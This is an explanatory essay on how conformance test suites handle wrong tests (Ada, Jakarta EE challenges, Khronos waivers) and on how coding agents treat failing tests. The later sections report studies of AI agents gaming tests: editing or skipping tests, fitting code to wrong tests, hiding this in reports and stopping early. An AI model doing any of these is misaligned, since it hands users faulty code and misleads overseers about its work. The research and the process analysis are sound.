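By the time the testers finished with AdaMagic in October 1995, 313 tests had been withdrawn from version 2.0 of the Ada suite. An appendix to the AdaMagic report lists each one with the reasons. Newly written tests were wrong much more often than old ones. The suite's maintainers had withdrawn 15 of the 55 tests for object-oriented programming and 17 of the 27 for the predefined language environment, compared with about 7% of the tests carried over from the suite for the previous edition of Ada. The user guide for version 2.0 was only eight months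 old, so few compilers can have run the new tests. A claim that a test is wrong is more plausible for a new test than for one that many compilers have passed for years.

The Ada Validation Facility, not the vendor, removed the withdrawn tests when it prepared a customized copy of the suite for each compiler.

### Challenging a Jakarta EE test

The Eclipse Foundation hosts Jakarta EE, a family of specifications for server software written in Java. Companies such as IBM, Oracle, Fujitsu and Payara help run it. Each specification has its own project team, which also produces the conformance suite, called a Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK).

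The published process of Jakarta EE starts from the principle that the specification overrules the tests. If the two conflict, the test is wrong, however many products pass it. A vendor who finds such a conflict can file a "challenge", which is a request to exclude the test:

1. The vendor settles its own position. A challenge must represent the consensus of the whole organization that produces the implementation, so engineers at one company can't use the process to continue an internal argument.
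2. The vendor files the challenge on the project's issue tracker. It names the section of the specification, the test, the exact version of the suite and the implementation. It also explains why the test is invalid and what the correct behaviour would be, and attaches supporting material such as logs.
3. The project decides, ideally within two weeks. A project lead or a triage team resolves the challenge once the committers, the people with the right to change the project's files, have reached a consensus or failed to reach one. Speed matters because an open challenge might keep a product off the market.
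4. If the project accepts the challenge, it excludes the test and immediately releases a new official suite with an updated exclude list. The test framework has to be able to read the list, so the test drops out automatically for everyone who runs that release.
5. If the project rejects the challenge, the vendor can appeal. Technical disagreements go to the Eclipse Foundation's grievance procedure. Complaints that the project broke the process go to the Jakarta EE Specification Committee, which considers only due process and can reopen the challenge.

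A challenge needs one of four grounds. Suppose a specification requires a server to answer a request for a missing page with the error code 404:

| Ground | Example |
|---|---|
| The test conflicts with the specification | It expects the code 403 |
| The test requires more than the specification | It expects 404 and a particular error message |
| The specification's requirement is not sufficiently implementable | The server must also state when the page will return, which it cannot know |
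| The test is not portable or depends on one implementation | It looks for the code in a log file that only one product writes |

A test that expects a particular message is stricter than the specification, which leaves that choice open. The same problem is familiar from C and JSON. The requirement to state when the page will return is a fault in the specification itself, so a test that checks for it may still be faithful to the specification.

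Vendors can't use a challenge to dispute whether a requirement is useful. A project would immediately close a challenge based on speed, which is the reason QuickJS-ng's developers give for some of their exclusions. Anyone who thinks a requirement is a mistake has to get the specification changed.

A vendor also can't challenge another product's claim to have passed, because certification is an honour system. Nor can it use a challenge to report that a necessary check is missing or to restore an excluded test. Those requests go into the tracker as proposed improvements, and the process sets no deadline for them. As first published, the rules also let tests be removed between major or minor releases of the suite but allowed new ones only in those releases.

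The Eclipse Foundation's *Jakarta EE TCK Process* has changed since then. An important revision in 2022 dealt with repairing tests, and version 1.4.2 (2026) was current in April 2026.

Vendors run the official suite themselves and publish a summary with the number of tests they ran and passed. Before approving a certificate, reviewers should check that the number of passes is consistent with that of the first implementation used to validate the suite. Suppose the first implementation passed 2,000 tests, and a later one reports 1,985 passes and no failures. The later one has a pass rate of 100% even though 15 tests are missing from its results.

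This check works only if someone carries it out. Ed Bratt of Oracle, a member of the Specification Committee, thought most certificates were approved automatically because nobody had objected within 14 days (Bratt, 2024, in *Proposed text for TCK Process Clarification (Issue 74)*).

### What gets onto the exclude list

Jakarta EE's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives three reasons for excluding a test: an error in the test, an error in the specification, or an error in a "compatible implementation" that keeps the test from running properly.

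A bug in an implementation is a poor reason to exclude a test. A suite's maintainers do need at least one product that passes a test to show that passing is possible, and if a bug in their chosen product gets in the way, they can't be sure that the test itself works. But the test may be correct, and other products may pass it. Excluding it hides a real fault in one product, even though it treats every vendor equally. The maintainers should try the test on another implementation before they exclude it, and restore it once someone has fixed the bug.

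The reasons recorded in the official exclude list for Jakarta EE 9 vary in detail. One group of entries cites an accepted challenge by its issue number. Another excludes two security tests until the maintainers can merge a particular repair, with a note to remove the entries in a later release. The entry for a test of protocol upgrades has only blank comment lines above it, so a reader has to look elsewhere for the reason.

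### Khronos and the Waiver Statement

Khronos lets vendors change a faulty test first and reviews the change afterwards. A company that wants to certify a graphics product becomes an "adopter" and receives the tests' source code, which it has to adapt to its own system. It should not disable a test or change how the test is meant to work unless it has identified a potential bug in the test. It may not edit the code to work around limitations or bugs in its own implementation.

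An adopter who suspects a bug in a test must change the test and submit the results with a Waiver Statement that describes the suspected bug and the change that fixes it. The product must still meet the passing criteria, whereas the waivers for faulty graphics chips excuse a failure.

Suppose a specification permits any result from 0.49 to 0.51, but a test accepts only 0.50. An adopter whose chip returns 0.493 may widen the test's range to match the specification. If the chip returns 0.47, widening the range to include 0.47 would work around a fault in the chip. Both edits change only a number or two, so reviewers have to compare them with the specification to tell them apart.

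When a submission arrives, Khronos starts a review period by emailing the specification's working group and all of its adopters, who include the submitter's competitors. Any adopter, or any Khronos member that has signed the licence for the tests, can object to inappropriate changes to the tests, incorrectly reported results, or bugs in the tests that materially affected the outcome.

The working group then appoints a committee of at least five reviewers, not counting the company that made the submission. One reviewer contacts the company and tries to agree on a correction. If they can't agree, the committee votes on whether the submission needs one. Khronos defines a majority as 50% or more, so if a committee of six tied, both sides would seem to have a majority. The company can ask Khronos's board for a final decision.

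The main advantage of Khronos's process over Jakarta EE's is speed, because an adopter can submit results from a repaired test without waiting for upstream to release a new suite. But the repair at first covers only that submission, so another company may still fail the same wrong test. Khronos reduces this problem by having adopters record suspected bugs in its shared tracker and submit their source code changes.

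### When nobody resolves a challenge

If a Jakarta EE project can't reach consensus for a long time, the default recommendation is to exclude the test and address the dispute in a future revision of the specification.

Supporters of this default can point out that a wrong test keeps a conforming product from getting its certificate, and that the vendor may replace correct behaviour with incorrect behaviour just to pass. Excluding a correct test deprives every user of one check, but only until the specification is clarified. A long disagreement among a specification's maintainers also suggests that its text is unclear, and a product shouldn't fail for following one of two reasonable readings. Ada's maintainers made a similar choice in 1985, when they withdrew four tests over a question they couldn't resolve quickly.

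The main argument for leaving a disputed test in place is that excluding it by default rewards delay. A vendor whose product fails the test can get it excluded by prolonging the dispute, particularly if some of the committers are its employees. Products are also likely to implement an unclear requirement differently, so excluding the test removes a check where users may need it most.

For certification, excluding a disputed test is the better default, provided that the committers have examined it and really disagree. A certificate is all-or-nothing, so one disputed test can decide the outcome. With a pass fraction, developers can report the result both ways. If an implementation passes 990 of 1,000 tests and one of its ten failures is in dispute, the result is 99.0% with the test and 99.1% without it.

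Unanswered challenges are a harder case. Bratt reported in 2024 that the sentence about the default had confused vendors, and proposed asking every project whether it accepted unanswered challenges automatically. The Jakarta EE Specification Committee asked the projects in 2025, in *Spec. Leads, Please take action*. They could choose "active resolution", where a team member must approve a challenge, or "lazy consensus", where a challenge may succeed if nobody acts on it within a set time. The committee recommended a limit of 14 to 28 days, and said it would select lazy consensus with a 14-day limit for any project that didn't reply.

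Silence from committers is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because committers who have argued for months have at least read the clause, while those who say nothing for 14 days may be on holiday or may have left. *Jakarta EE Spec Committee* (2026), the Jakarta EE Specification Committee's minutes of a July meeting, mentions that inactive committers were blocking progress on the specification for RESTful web services. But such inactivity is also the best argument for lazy consensus, because a vendor who needs explicit approval from an inactive team could wait indefinitely.

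The committee's sample text for lazy consensus has two useful safeguards. Any member of the specification team can stop the automatic acceptance of a challenge by marking it for review. A vendor who relies on an automatically accepted challenge must also cite its issue number in every affected certification request until the project releases a revised suite, so readers can see which exclusions nobody reviewed.

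Khronos's process also favours the vendor by default, since a submission succeeds if the review committee neither resolves an objection nor extends the review period in time. This is a little safer than accepting an unanswered challenge, because every adopter has received notice of the submission.

Another question was what vendors could do after a challenge was accepted but before the fixed suite was released. Bratt's draft let a vendor request a certificate with an "exception statement" if the challenge had been accepted automatically. Bratt wanted such statements to be rare and thought a normal report should have no skips or failures. Kazumura (2024), who represents Fujitsu on the committee, suggested allowing the statement for any approved challenge until the fixed suite was available.

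Kazumura's rule seems fairer. Under Bratt's, a vendor would normally have to wait for the new suite if the project had accepted its challenge, but could apply at once if nobody had read the challenge. Kazumura also wanted the criteria in the common process, so that users could trust certificates for different specifications to mean much the same thing.

The Jakarta EE Specification Committee has not settled the matter. In January 2025, it noted that only the projects' own user guides were normative, not the common process. Its April 2026 minutes include a suggestion to simply enforce lazy consensus everywhere, but the committee reported no progress in its July minutes.

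### Repairing a test or dropping it

Jakarta EE's original rules allowed a project to exclude a wrong test in a service release (a small update to the test suite), but not to change the test. An earlier draft had prohibited only changes "that affect behavior". The published version left out those words and prohibited all changes.

Removing a test will not make a passing product fail, but editing one might. Removing wrong tests instead of editing them therefore protects vendors from having to keep up with a changing suite. In a discussion of the rules, Bratt (2019) described the aim as preventing "a moving target".

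However, excluding tests over a minor fault can remove a lot of useful testing. In one early case, many tests used a security certificate that came with the suite and was about to expire. *Exclude tests only*, a message to the committee, warned that excluding them all "would cripple the test suite". Maintainers also had to adapt tests to Java 11, a newer version of the language. *Adding or fixing tests in a TCK's service release* (Blevins, 2021) pointed out that this was strictly against the rules. Blevins had argued for allowing such repairs, but the committee had decided against it. By August 2022, the Jakarta EE Specification Committee (2022) was using a version of the process that made an exception for newer Java versions.

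A dispute over Jakarta Batch, the specification for jobs that run without a user present, led to a more general proposal. In *Proposal to update TCK process text to explicitly allow test modification*, Kurz (2022) explained that the project had responded to a challenge by loosening a test. The old test required one variable to have a certain value, and the new one accepted that value in either of two variables. An implementation that set neither variable would still fail, but it would have passed if the project had excluded the test.

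Kurz thought a straightforward reading of the rules prohibited this change, although the project had already released it. The proposed safeguard was that any implementation passing the old test should also pass the new one.

This condition protects existing products, but it can prevent a complete repair. Suppose a specification permits a function to return 1 or 2, and a test wrongly accepts 2 or 3:

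| Function returns | Specification | Original test | Loosened test | Fully corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | Permitted | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | Not permitted | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 4 | Not permitted | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The fully corrected test breaks Kurz's condition because it fails a product that returns 3, which used to pass. The loosened test satisfies the condition and still fails a product that returns 4. In general, suppose the old test accepts the set of results A and the specification permits the set C. The strictest test that passes every conforming product and every product that passed before accepts A ∪ C, the results in either set. If the old test was only too strict, A lies entirely within C, so loosening the test corrects it completely.

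Two other projects wanted to change tests whose purpose was sound. Jakarta Concurrency, which covers running tasks in parallel, had joined the Web Profile, a smaller selection of Jakarta EE specifications. Its tests used remote EJB, which the profile doesn't support, even though remote EJB wasn't what they were testing. *What are the allowed changes in point releases of TCKs?* objected that excluding the tests would lose coverage, and that a minor release would be "way too much overhead" if it required a specification update and a vote. Red Hat favoured letting the project team make whatever changes it considered appropriate.

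In the other case, *Exception to update test in service release* asked for permission to change a Jakarta Security test. Red Hat had objected convincingly to an internal detail that the test used for tracking, which was unrelated to the behaviour it was meant to check.

The committee members disagreed about the general rule. In the thread *Comments regarding allowing Alternate tests in TCK patch-releases* (Marlow, 2022), Bratt supported "alternate tests", which let a vendor pass either the original test or a new one, on the condition that they never cause rework for a vendor, make its certificate look different, create extra reporting or change what the suite requires. Emily Jiang of IBM replied that alternates might survive into later releases unless someone cleaned them up. Jiang also doubted that they were needed, since vendors could already choose which service release to use. Scott Marlow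 worried that without a way to update tests, projects couldn't deal with problems they discovered late.

In the example above, an alternate test that accepts 1 or 2 has the same effect as the loosened test, because a product that returns 3 still passes the original. Jiang's concern therefore applies to both approaches. Products that return 3 will keep passing unless someone removes the old allowance.

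The Jakarta EE Specification Committee first treated the Concurrency project as a special case. In July 2022, it voted seven to none to let the project update its tests, on the grounds that the changes added no tests and didn't affect what the existing ones checked (Jakarta EE Specification Committee, *Jakarta EE Spec Committee*, 2022). In October, the committee discussed what should happen if an updated test broke an existing implementation. In November, it raised no objection to merging a revised rule on updating test suites in service releases.

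If a test's objective is invalid, upstream should drop the test because there is nothing worth repairing. If the objective is sound but the code is faulty, upstream should usually repair it. Upstream can loosen the test immediately and leave any tightening for the next major or minor release, when vendors expect new requirements.

Repaired tests can be wrong too. In 2024, Bratt called it "a bit of a process gap" that a project could revise a suite without traceable confirmation from any vendor that someone had verified the revised version. Running the repaired test on at least two implementations, including one that failed the old version for the disputed reason, would help close that gap.

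Repairs also reach vendors unevenly. In March 2026, Jakarta EE (2026) planned another service release of its main suite to deal with a challenge about persistence (storing data). The platform team asked how vendors would learn about such releases. In April, the committee answered that no new channels were necessary and that vendors didn't have to use the latest release, because all the releases were valid. Khronos similarly lets earlier certificates stand when it updates its tests. This is fair to vendors, but two products with the same certificate may have passed slightly different tests, so a published score should name the exact release of the suite.

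### What a private skip list lacks

A coding agent that decides a test is wrong can add it to a skip list in seconds. The official procedures differ in several ways:

| | Jakarta EE | Khronos | Agent's private skip list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The specification project | Other adopters and Khronos members | The agent |
| Who can read the reason? | Anyone, in the issue tracker | The reviewers | Anyone with the file, if the agent recorded a reason |
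| Whom does the exclusion or change cover? | Everyone who uses the new suite | One submission, until Khronos changes the test | The agent's own implementation |
| What if nobody reviews it? | It depends on the project | The submission succeeds | The exclusion is already in effect |

The people who review a challenge may not be neutral, since many work for vendors and may have failed the same test. But at least some gain nothing from the exclusion, and competitors have good reason to look for mistakes in each other's arguments. An agent told to raise a pass fraction, however, benefits from every exclusion it approves.

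Applying an exclusion to everyone gives other vendors a reason to object. Suppose two engines each pass 990 of 1,000 tests, and the first engine's developers want to exclude five that only their engine fails. If upstream withdraws those tests, the first engine's score rises from 99.0% to 99.5%, while the second's falls very slightly, to 985 out of 995, and its developers will want to know why. They would get no such warning if the first team excluded the tests in a private file. Khronos's hardware waivers apply only to certain devices, but other vendors can see which ones.

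Publishing the reason for an appeal lets outsiders correct it, though vendors may be reluctant to reveal that they failed a test. An earlier JBoss guide to the test suite for CDI, a Java specification for connecting the parts of a program, offered private appeals to implementers who were uncomfortable with public ones. This may encourage vendors to report wrong tests they would otherwise work around quietly. But other teams can't check an argument they haven't seen, so the maintainers should at least publish the reason if they accept the appeal.

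An agent can use the same procedures. It can report the test upstream, or prepare a report for a person to send, and record the test as an expected failure with a link to the issue. Until the upstream maintainers agree that the test is wrong, it should stay in the denominator and count as failed. If the agent is right, its score will be slightly too low in the meantime. In a suite of 50,000 tests, one wrong test lowers the score by 0.002 percentage points.

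## What coding agents do with tests they fail

A coding agent that fails a test can make two opposite errors. It can exclude a valid test, which hides a fault in the implementation. Or it can bend correct code to satisfy a wrong test, which adds a fault and records it as a pass. What counts as an error depends on whether the test is right:

| What the agent does | If the test is valid | If the test is wrong |
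|---|---|---|
| Changes the code until the test passes | Repairs a fault | Adds a fault |
| Excludes the test | Hides a fault | Is right about the test, but nobody has checked |
| Leaves the test failing and reports it as suspect | Costs a reviewer some time | Helps everyone who uses the suite |

An agent often can't be certain which column it is in. Reporting is the safest choice because its worst outcome is a wasted review.

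Code distorted to pass a test is harder to notice than an unjustified exclusion, because it shows up as an ordinary pass. An exclusion appears in a skip list or reduces the number of tests counted. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), a study of agents that rebuild existing applications, describes an agent that treated a timing fault in the test set-up as a requirement and implemented it. The study attributes the error to the specification rather than the agent, which followed the material it was given. That judgment is fair if the agent has only the tests. An agent working on a conformance suite can also read the written specification, so it has less excuse.

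### Why a reward for passing tests favours both errors

Developers train many coding agents by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. For example, in *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding agent that was rewarded only if all of a task's tests passed.

Under a reward like this, an agent gets the same reward for changing code to fit a wrong test as for fixing a real fault. It also gets that reward for excluding a valid test if the grader uses the agent's copy of the tests. It gets nothing for leaving the test failing and reporting it. Graders can restore the original test files before scoring, as FrogNano's do, but this removes only the reward for editing the tests, not the reward for fitting code to a wrong test.

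It may seem sensible to punish an agent whenever it claims that a test is wrong. This would discourage bad excuses, but it would also make bending code more attractive. Suppose that a test really is wrong. A pass earns 1 point, a failure earns 0, and an agent caught bending code loses 4 points. If reviewers catch a fraction d of such cases, bending code earns (1 − d) − 4d, or 1 − 5d, on average. Reviewers could treat reports in two ways:

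- They check each report, and an accepted one earns the same point as a pass. If they accept 80% of correct reports, reporting earns 0.8 points on average. Bending code pays better only if they catch it less than 4% of the time.
- They deduct a point for every report. The agent's best honest option is then to leave the test failing and say nothing, for 0 points. Bending code pays better whenever they catch it less than 20% of the time.

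The blanket penalty also means that the faulty test goes unreported. A small penalty for rejected reports would be better because it would discourage an agent from disputing every failure but still let it dispute those where it has good evidence.

### ImpossibleBench

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents pass tests that no correct program can pass. It alters tests from two existing benchmarks so that they contradict the written task. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. Any pass violates the specification, so nobody has to judge case by case whether a pass is legitimate.

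An AI model wrote two altered versions of each task. One changes a single expected value, and the other adds a check that contradicts an existing one. For tasks from SWE-bench, the researchers confirmed that the altered tests failed both with the known correct fix and with no fix. They had no standard solutions for LiveCodeBench, a set of single-function programming problems, and didn't check those changes.

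The agents could edit the test files but had instructions not to. The instructions also told them to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. They had up to ten attempts, with feedback after each failure. These are the shares of SWE-bench tasks that three models nevertheless passed:

| Model | One changed value | Contradictory checks | Contradictory checks, with a way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
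| GPT-5 | 76% | 54% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 50% | Much smaller drop |
| o3 | 39% | 49% | 12% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70% of the tasks with one changed value, and Sonnet 4 passed 48%. Models committed far fewer violations on the simpler LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of those with one changed value.

The last column of the table shows the effect of letting the model end the run by flagging the task for a person. The instructions already told the models to stop and explain, but the set-up kept sending them back to try again. GPT-5 and o3 violated the specification much less often when flagging the task ended the run. This suggests that permission to object works better when the agent has a way to report the objection.

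The wording of the instructions also affected the rate. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory checks, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under a loose instruction to 1% under the strictest one, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. Removing the demand to pass all the tests had little effect alone. On SWE-bench, a looser instruction raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

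Zhong and colleagues also tried restricting access to the tests. Hiding them reduced violations to almost zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented edits and preserved legitimate performance, although models could still fit their code to the tests. Read-only access suits a conformance project best, because the agent needs to see which tests fail and why.

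In these rates, ImpossibleBench counts both editing a wrong test and changing correct code to pass it as cheating. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory checks, Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including fitting the code to the tests. An agent that edits a wrong test may be right about the test and only lack permission to change it, whereas one that fits its code to the test gives users faulty code. The rates also provide little evidence about excluding valid tests, because the deciding test in each altered task is wrong.

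Another reason the SWE-bench rates are approximate is that some alterations broke the whole test file, for instance by stopping it from compiling. An agent can't pass such a file without editing it, even if it would otherwise leave wrong tests alone. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later study that reused the benchmark, so left out 54 of the 348 tasks with one changed value and 66 of the 348 with contradictory checks.

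### Models released in 2026

The models tested in ImpossibleBench are now more than a year old. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined apparent passes on coding benchmarks and found that the share involving a violation generally rose from one model release to the next, then fell with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The rates depend on how many loopholes each task leaves open, so they describe the models' behaviour on those benchmarks rather than a fixed trait.

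In early December 2026, the AI safety startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for many models across 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives these figures:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places. Gray Swan counts any loophole a model exploits to earn a good score without completing the task. Its rates therefore don't isolate skipped tests, but they do show that the choice of model matters a great deal.

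Even the low rates could matter in a long project. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, says that "a rate that looks small still adds up to frequent dishonest actions". If an agent had 100 independent opportunities to cheat, the chance of at least one violation would be 55% at Gray Swan's measured rate of 0.8%, and 98% at its measured rate of 4.1%. A conformance project with thousands of failing tests might offer many more opportunities, though nobody has shown that the rates carry over to such projects.

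Other studies disagree about how common the problem is. *CheatBench* (September 2026) tested frontier models on ten categories of task, including coding and mathematical research, and concluded that they were still highly prone to cheating. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) found little cheating in small repositories that offered a tempting shortcut. In 12 runs, most of the 14 agent configurations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done, and the worst two did so twice.

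Parikh also had a user insist on something that the repository's own documentation contradicted. Agents again differed widely. Two went along without mentioning the contradiction in all six replies, while some never did this. An agent whose test contradicts the specification is in a similar position.

An agent can handle a wrong test well even under pressure. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes a simulated case in which a wrong test blocked the release of a school exercise. Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the test was wrong, refused every request for a workaround and handed in correct code with one test still failing. The exercise was a week late, but no student received a wrong grade.

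### Truthgate and disclosure

An agent that distorts its code to pass a test may still admit doing so. Ghosh (2026) studied this in *Truthgate* by comparing what agents reported with records the agents couldn't edit.

A pilot used Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on 36 runs in which two tests contradicted each other. Ghosh tried three versions of the instructions, with 12 runs each:

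| Instructions | Reported "not done" | Said "done" and disclosed the problem | Said "done" and hid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing tests not forbidden | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Editing forbidden, and "If the tests cannot all pass, say so" | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Editing forbidden, without that sentence | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The added sentence seems to have helped, but the evidence is weak. If it made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as 12 against 8 about 9% of the time. In half of the last 12 runs, Ghosh also told the model that "not done" would block a release. This probably doesn't explain the result, since the four "done" reports were split evenly between those runs and the other six.

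In the first row, the model edited the contradictory test in all nine runs that ended in "done" and reported the edit each time. A reviewer who looked only at the edits might have accused it of lying.

The main study used LiveCodeBench tasks from ImpossibleBench and three Claude models:

| Model | Passed with one changed value | Passed with contradictory checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 (43%) | 0 of 90 |
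| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 (5.6%) | 0 of 90 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 (3.3%) | 0 of 60 |

Every pass came from code written to satisfy the incorrect test. Sonnet's 43% is far above the 2.9% that GPT-5 scored on similar tasks in 2025, but the instructions and tools differed, so the figures are not a fair basis for ranking the two models.

Repeated failures rarely led the agents to fit their code to a wrong test. In 16 of 55 cases, including some from a later condition, the agent fitted its first version to the wrong test before running any tests. The number of failures in a row didn't predict which agents would cheat. Developers should therefore give instructions about wrong tests before the work starts, rather than step in once an agent seems stuck.

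One extra sentence in the instructions made a large difference. Ghosh ran Sonnet on the same 60 tasks with different additions:

| What the added sentence told Sonnet | Tasks passed by bending the code |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests to make them pass | 1 |

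Sonnet solved about as many of the original tasks with the three most effective sentences (28 or 29 of 30) as without them (29 of 30). The plain rule worked best even though it mentioned no observer, so the risk of being caught can't be the whole explanation. A repeat of the "recorded" condition gave a similar result, with 6 violations against 24.

The agents rarely disclosed the bent code unless asked. When Ghosh asked for a final report on the work and anything the user should know, they admitted it in all 55 cases. Without the request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of their 52 cases, and Haiku had mentioned it in two of three. The silence is weaker evidence of concealment than it seems, because a run ended as soon as the tests passed and the models wrote little text along the way. But a developer who read only the test results would not have known about the bent code, and asking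 for a report takes little effort.

The final files also do not always show that an agent edited a test. In three runs, Sonnet changed a test and then restored it, so the edit appeared only in the record of its actions.

Truthgate also found a wrong test by accident. One of the original, supposedly sound tasks had a visible test that contradicted the task's description. In three runs, agents changed their code to satisfy the test instead of the description, and the study's scoring counted these runs as honest passes. Outside an experiment, nobody knows in advance which tests are wrong, so code changed to satisfy a wrong test normally looks like an honest pass.

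Apart from the pilot, all of this evidence comes from one company's models working on single functions. An agent building a JavaScript engine has far more code in which a special case could go unnoticed. Its final report might also have to cover hundreds of decisions, and Ghosh didn't test whether agents would remember and disclose them all.

### How often agents skip tests

Few studies count skips separately. The most direct count is in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, for which Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents small programming projects with three steps each. In 504 steps, no agent added a marker to skip a test.

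The same study found another possible sign of weakened tests: 45 steps removed checks from existing test files, 101 lines in all. Such removals can be legitimate, since a new feature can make an old check obsolete. The agent's version never passed its tests while the project's original tests failed.

Finding no skips in 504 steps is reassuring for small projects, but these agents had little reason to skip anything. The main files had only 57 to 123 lines each, and without the rules file that Dhuri was testing, the agents' finished projects passed 98.2% of the hidden tests on average. A young JavaScript engine, by contrast, may fail tens of thousands of tests. Even if the steps were independent, the true skip rate could be as high as about 0.6%, which would mean about 60 skips in a project of 10,000 steps.

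Kim and colleagues, who developed FrogNano, looked for skips as part of a wider search for cheating. One of their categories covers agents that add a skip or expected-failure marker to an existing test, but not to a temporary test they wrote for themselves. The developers first used simple rules to flag about a fifth of the runs as suspicious, and AI judges then confirmed attempted cheating in 2.5% of them. Most confirmed attempts weakened a test that counted towards the grade, so at most a minority were skips.

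The judges distinguished weakening a test from adapting it to a legitimate change mainly by asking whether the known correct fix would pass the new version. About five of their judgements were still borderline, because the agent had replaced the expected value with an equally strict one that matched its own honest but different solution. An agent that misreads a clause of a specification and "corrects" a valid test would look much the same. Conformance projects don't have a known correct fix, so reviewers have to check the change against the specification.

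Both studies used tasks that take an agent one session or a few steps. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used AI judges to examine real coding sessions. In a public collection of 4,990 sessions, 1.9% included a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission. The rate was 0.0% in 3,671 sessions from Transluce, a research organization. The difference shows how much the rate depends on who uses the agents and for what. This category could include unauthorized test skips, but also many other actions.

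### Long conformance projects

Agents in long projects may stop early without skipping or altering any tests. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) had agents build on their own code over many steps and found that they typically stopped once the visible tests or their own tests passed. Few failures came from running out of time. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of the steps, Claude Fable 5.1 failed 51% and Grok 4.7 failed 86%.

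In one run, Fable 5.1 built a layout engine for web pages that passed every visible test but incorrectly sized floats, which are boxes that text flows around. Only two visible tests covered float layout, while 22 hidden ones did. A skip list can have the same effect. If developers skip 20 of a feature's 22 tests in the daily run, the agent may pass the other two and treat the feature as finished.

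Tests that an agent writes are a poor substitute for an independent conformance suite because they reflect the agent's misunderstandings. In Dhuri's study, the agent Codex CLI read a general rule as requiring requests to include an extra field, which the tasks had never mentioned. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, it reported the task complete and all tests passing. Its own tests did pass, but more than half of the hidden tests failed. An independent suite guards against this, as long as the agent can't change it to match its own reading.

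Agents in conformance projects usually run the suite throughout development. *Building to the Test* (2026) warns that if an agent can run its checker while it works, a passing score doesn't show that it built what the developer asked for. Developers can hide some tests from the agent, but test262 is public and an agent may have been trained on it.

The best evidence about skipping in such projects is still anecdotal. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote a JavaScript engine called JSSE in early 2026. The project's developer describes pushing back when the agent skipped tasks it judged too hard. Skipping a task differs from excluding a test, but it has the same effect on the score if the runner skips tests of unimplemented features, as in the plan for the "we" browser.

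One developer's account shows behaviour that short experiments would miss, since their tasks rarely give an agent a long list of jobs to choose from. It can't show how often this behaviour occurs or whether other agents do the same. The developer could push back only after noticing that the agent had skipped something.

People also decide which tests to skip in these projects. *writing a js engine using claude code* lists three groups of skipped tests: Temporal, internationalization and a handful that need a newer version of Unicode than the Go programming language supports. An engine written in Go could include its own character tables, so the Unicode gap isn't a true platform limit, and those tests should count as failures until the developer adds the tables or Go supports the newer version. Readers can make that correction because the developer published the reason for the skips.

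## How to judge a claim about one failing test

When an agent or a developer says that a failing test shouldn't count, a reviewer can check the claim in six steps:

1. Name the ground for the claim.
2. Read the clause in the right version of the specification.
3. Reduce the test to the smallest program that still shows the disagreement.
4. Run that program on independent implementations.
5. Search upstream's issues and the history of the test.
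6. State what result would refute the claim, and look for it.

Reading the clause usually settles the claim, because the specification takes precedence over both the tests and the engines. The other steps mostly catch mistakes about what the clause means or what the test does.

### Naming the ground

"This test is invalid" is too vague to check, because each ground for exclusion needs different evidence:

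| Ground | Evidence needed | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is optional | A clause that lets implementations leave it out | A clause that requires it in the claimed version |
| The specification allows several results | A clause that grants the choice | The implementation's result is outside the permitted range |
| The platform can't support the test | A missing capability that the specification excuses | Another implementation passes on the same platform with reasonable effort |
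| The test is wrong | A description of a conforming implementation that would fail it | The clause requires exactly what the test expects |

An agent must prove the specific reason it gives for skipping a test. If the reviewer finds that a supposedly optional feature is mandatory and the agent then blames the platform, that is a new claim, which the reviewer should assess from the start.

### Reading the clause

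An implementation can be right under one edition of a specification and wrong under another. In evilpies' *[meta] Test262 Issues*, a long-running Firefox bug report, a contributor listed 53 tests that Firefox 33 failed in 2014. The tests came from a version of test262 for ES5, the fifth edition of the language, but Firefox already had some features of the sixth. Jeff Walden, who worked on Firefox's JavaScript engine, sorted the failures by cause:

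| Cause, according to Walden | Tests |
|---|---|
| Changes and additions in the sixth edition | 7 |
| Known or suspected effects of the browser's unusual global object | 32 |
| Faults in Firefox | 14 |

Three of the seven outdated tests concern Object.getOwnPropertyNames, a function that lists an object's properties. ES5 required the function to throw an error if a script passed it a string or a boolean (true or false) instead of an object, but the sixth edition dropped that requirement. Firefox's failures on these tests therefore count against a claim to conform to ES5, but not against a claim to conform to the sixth edition.

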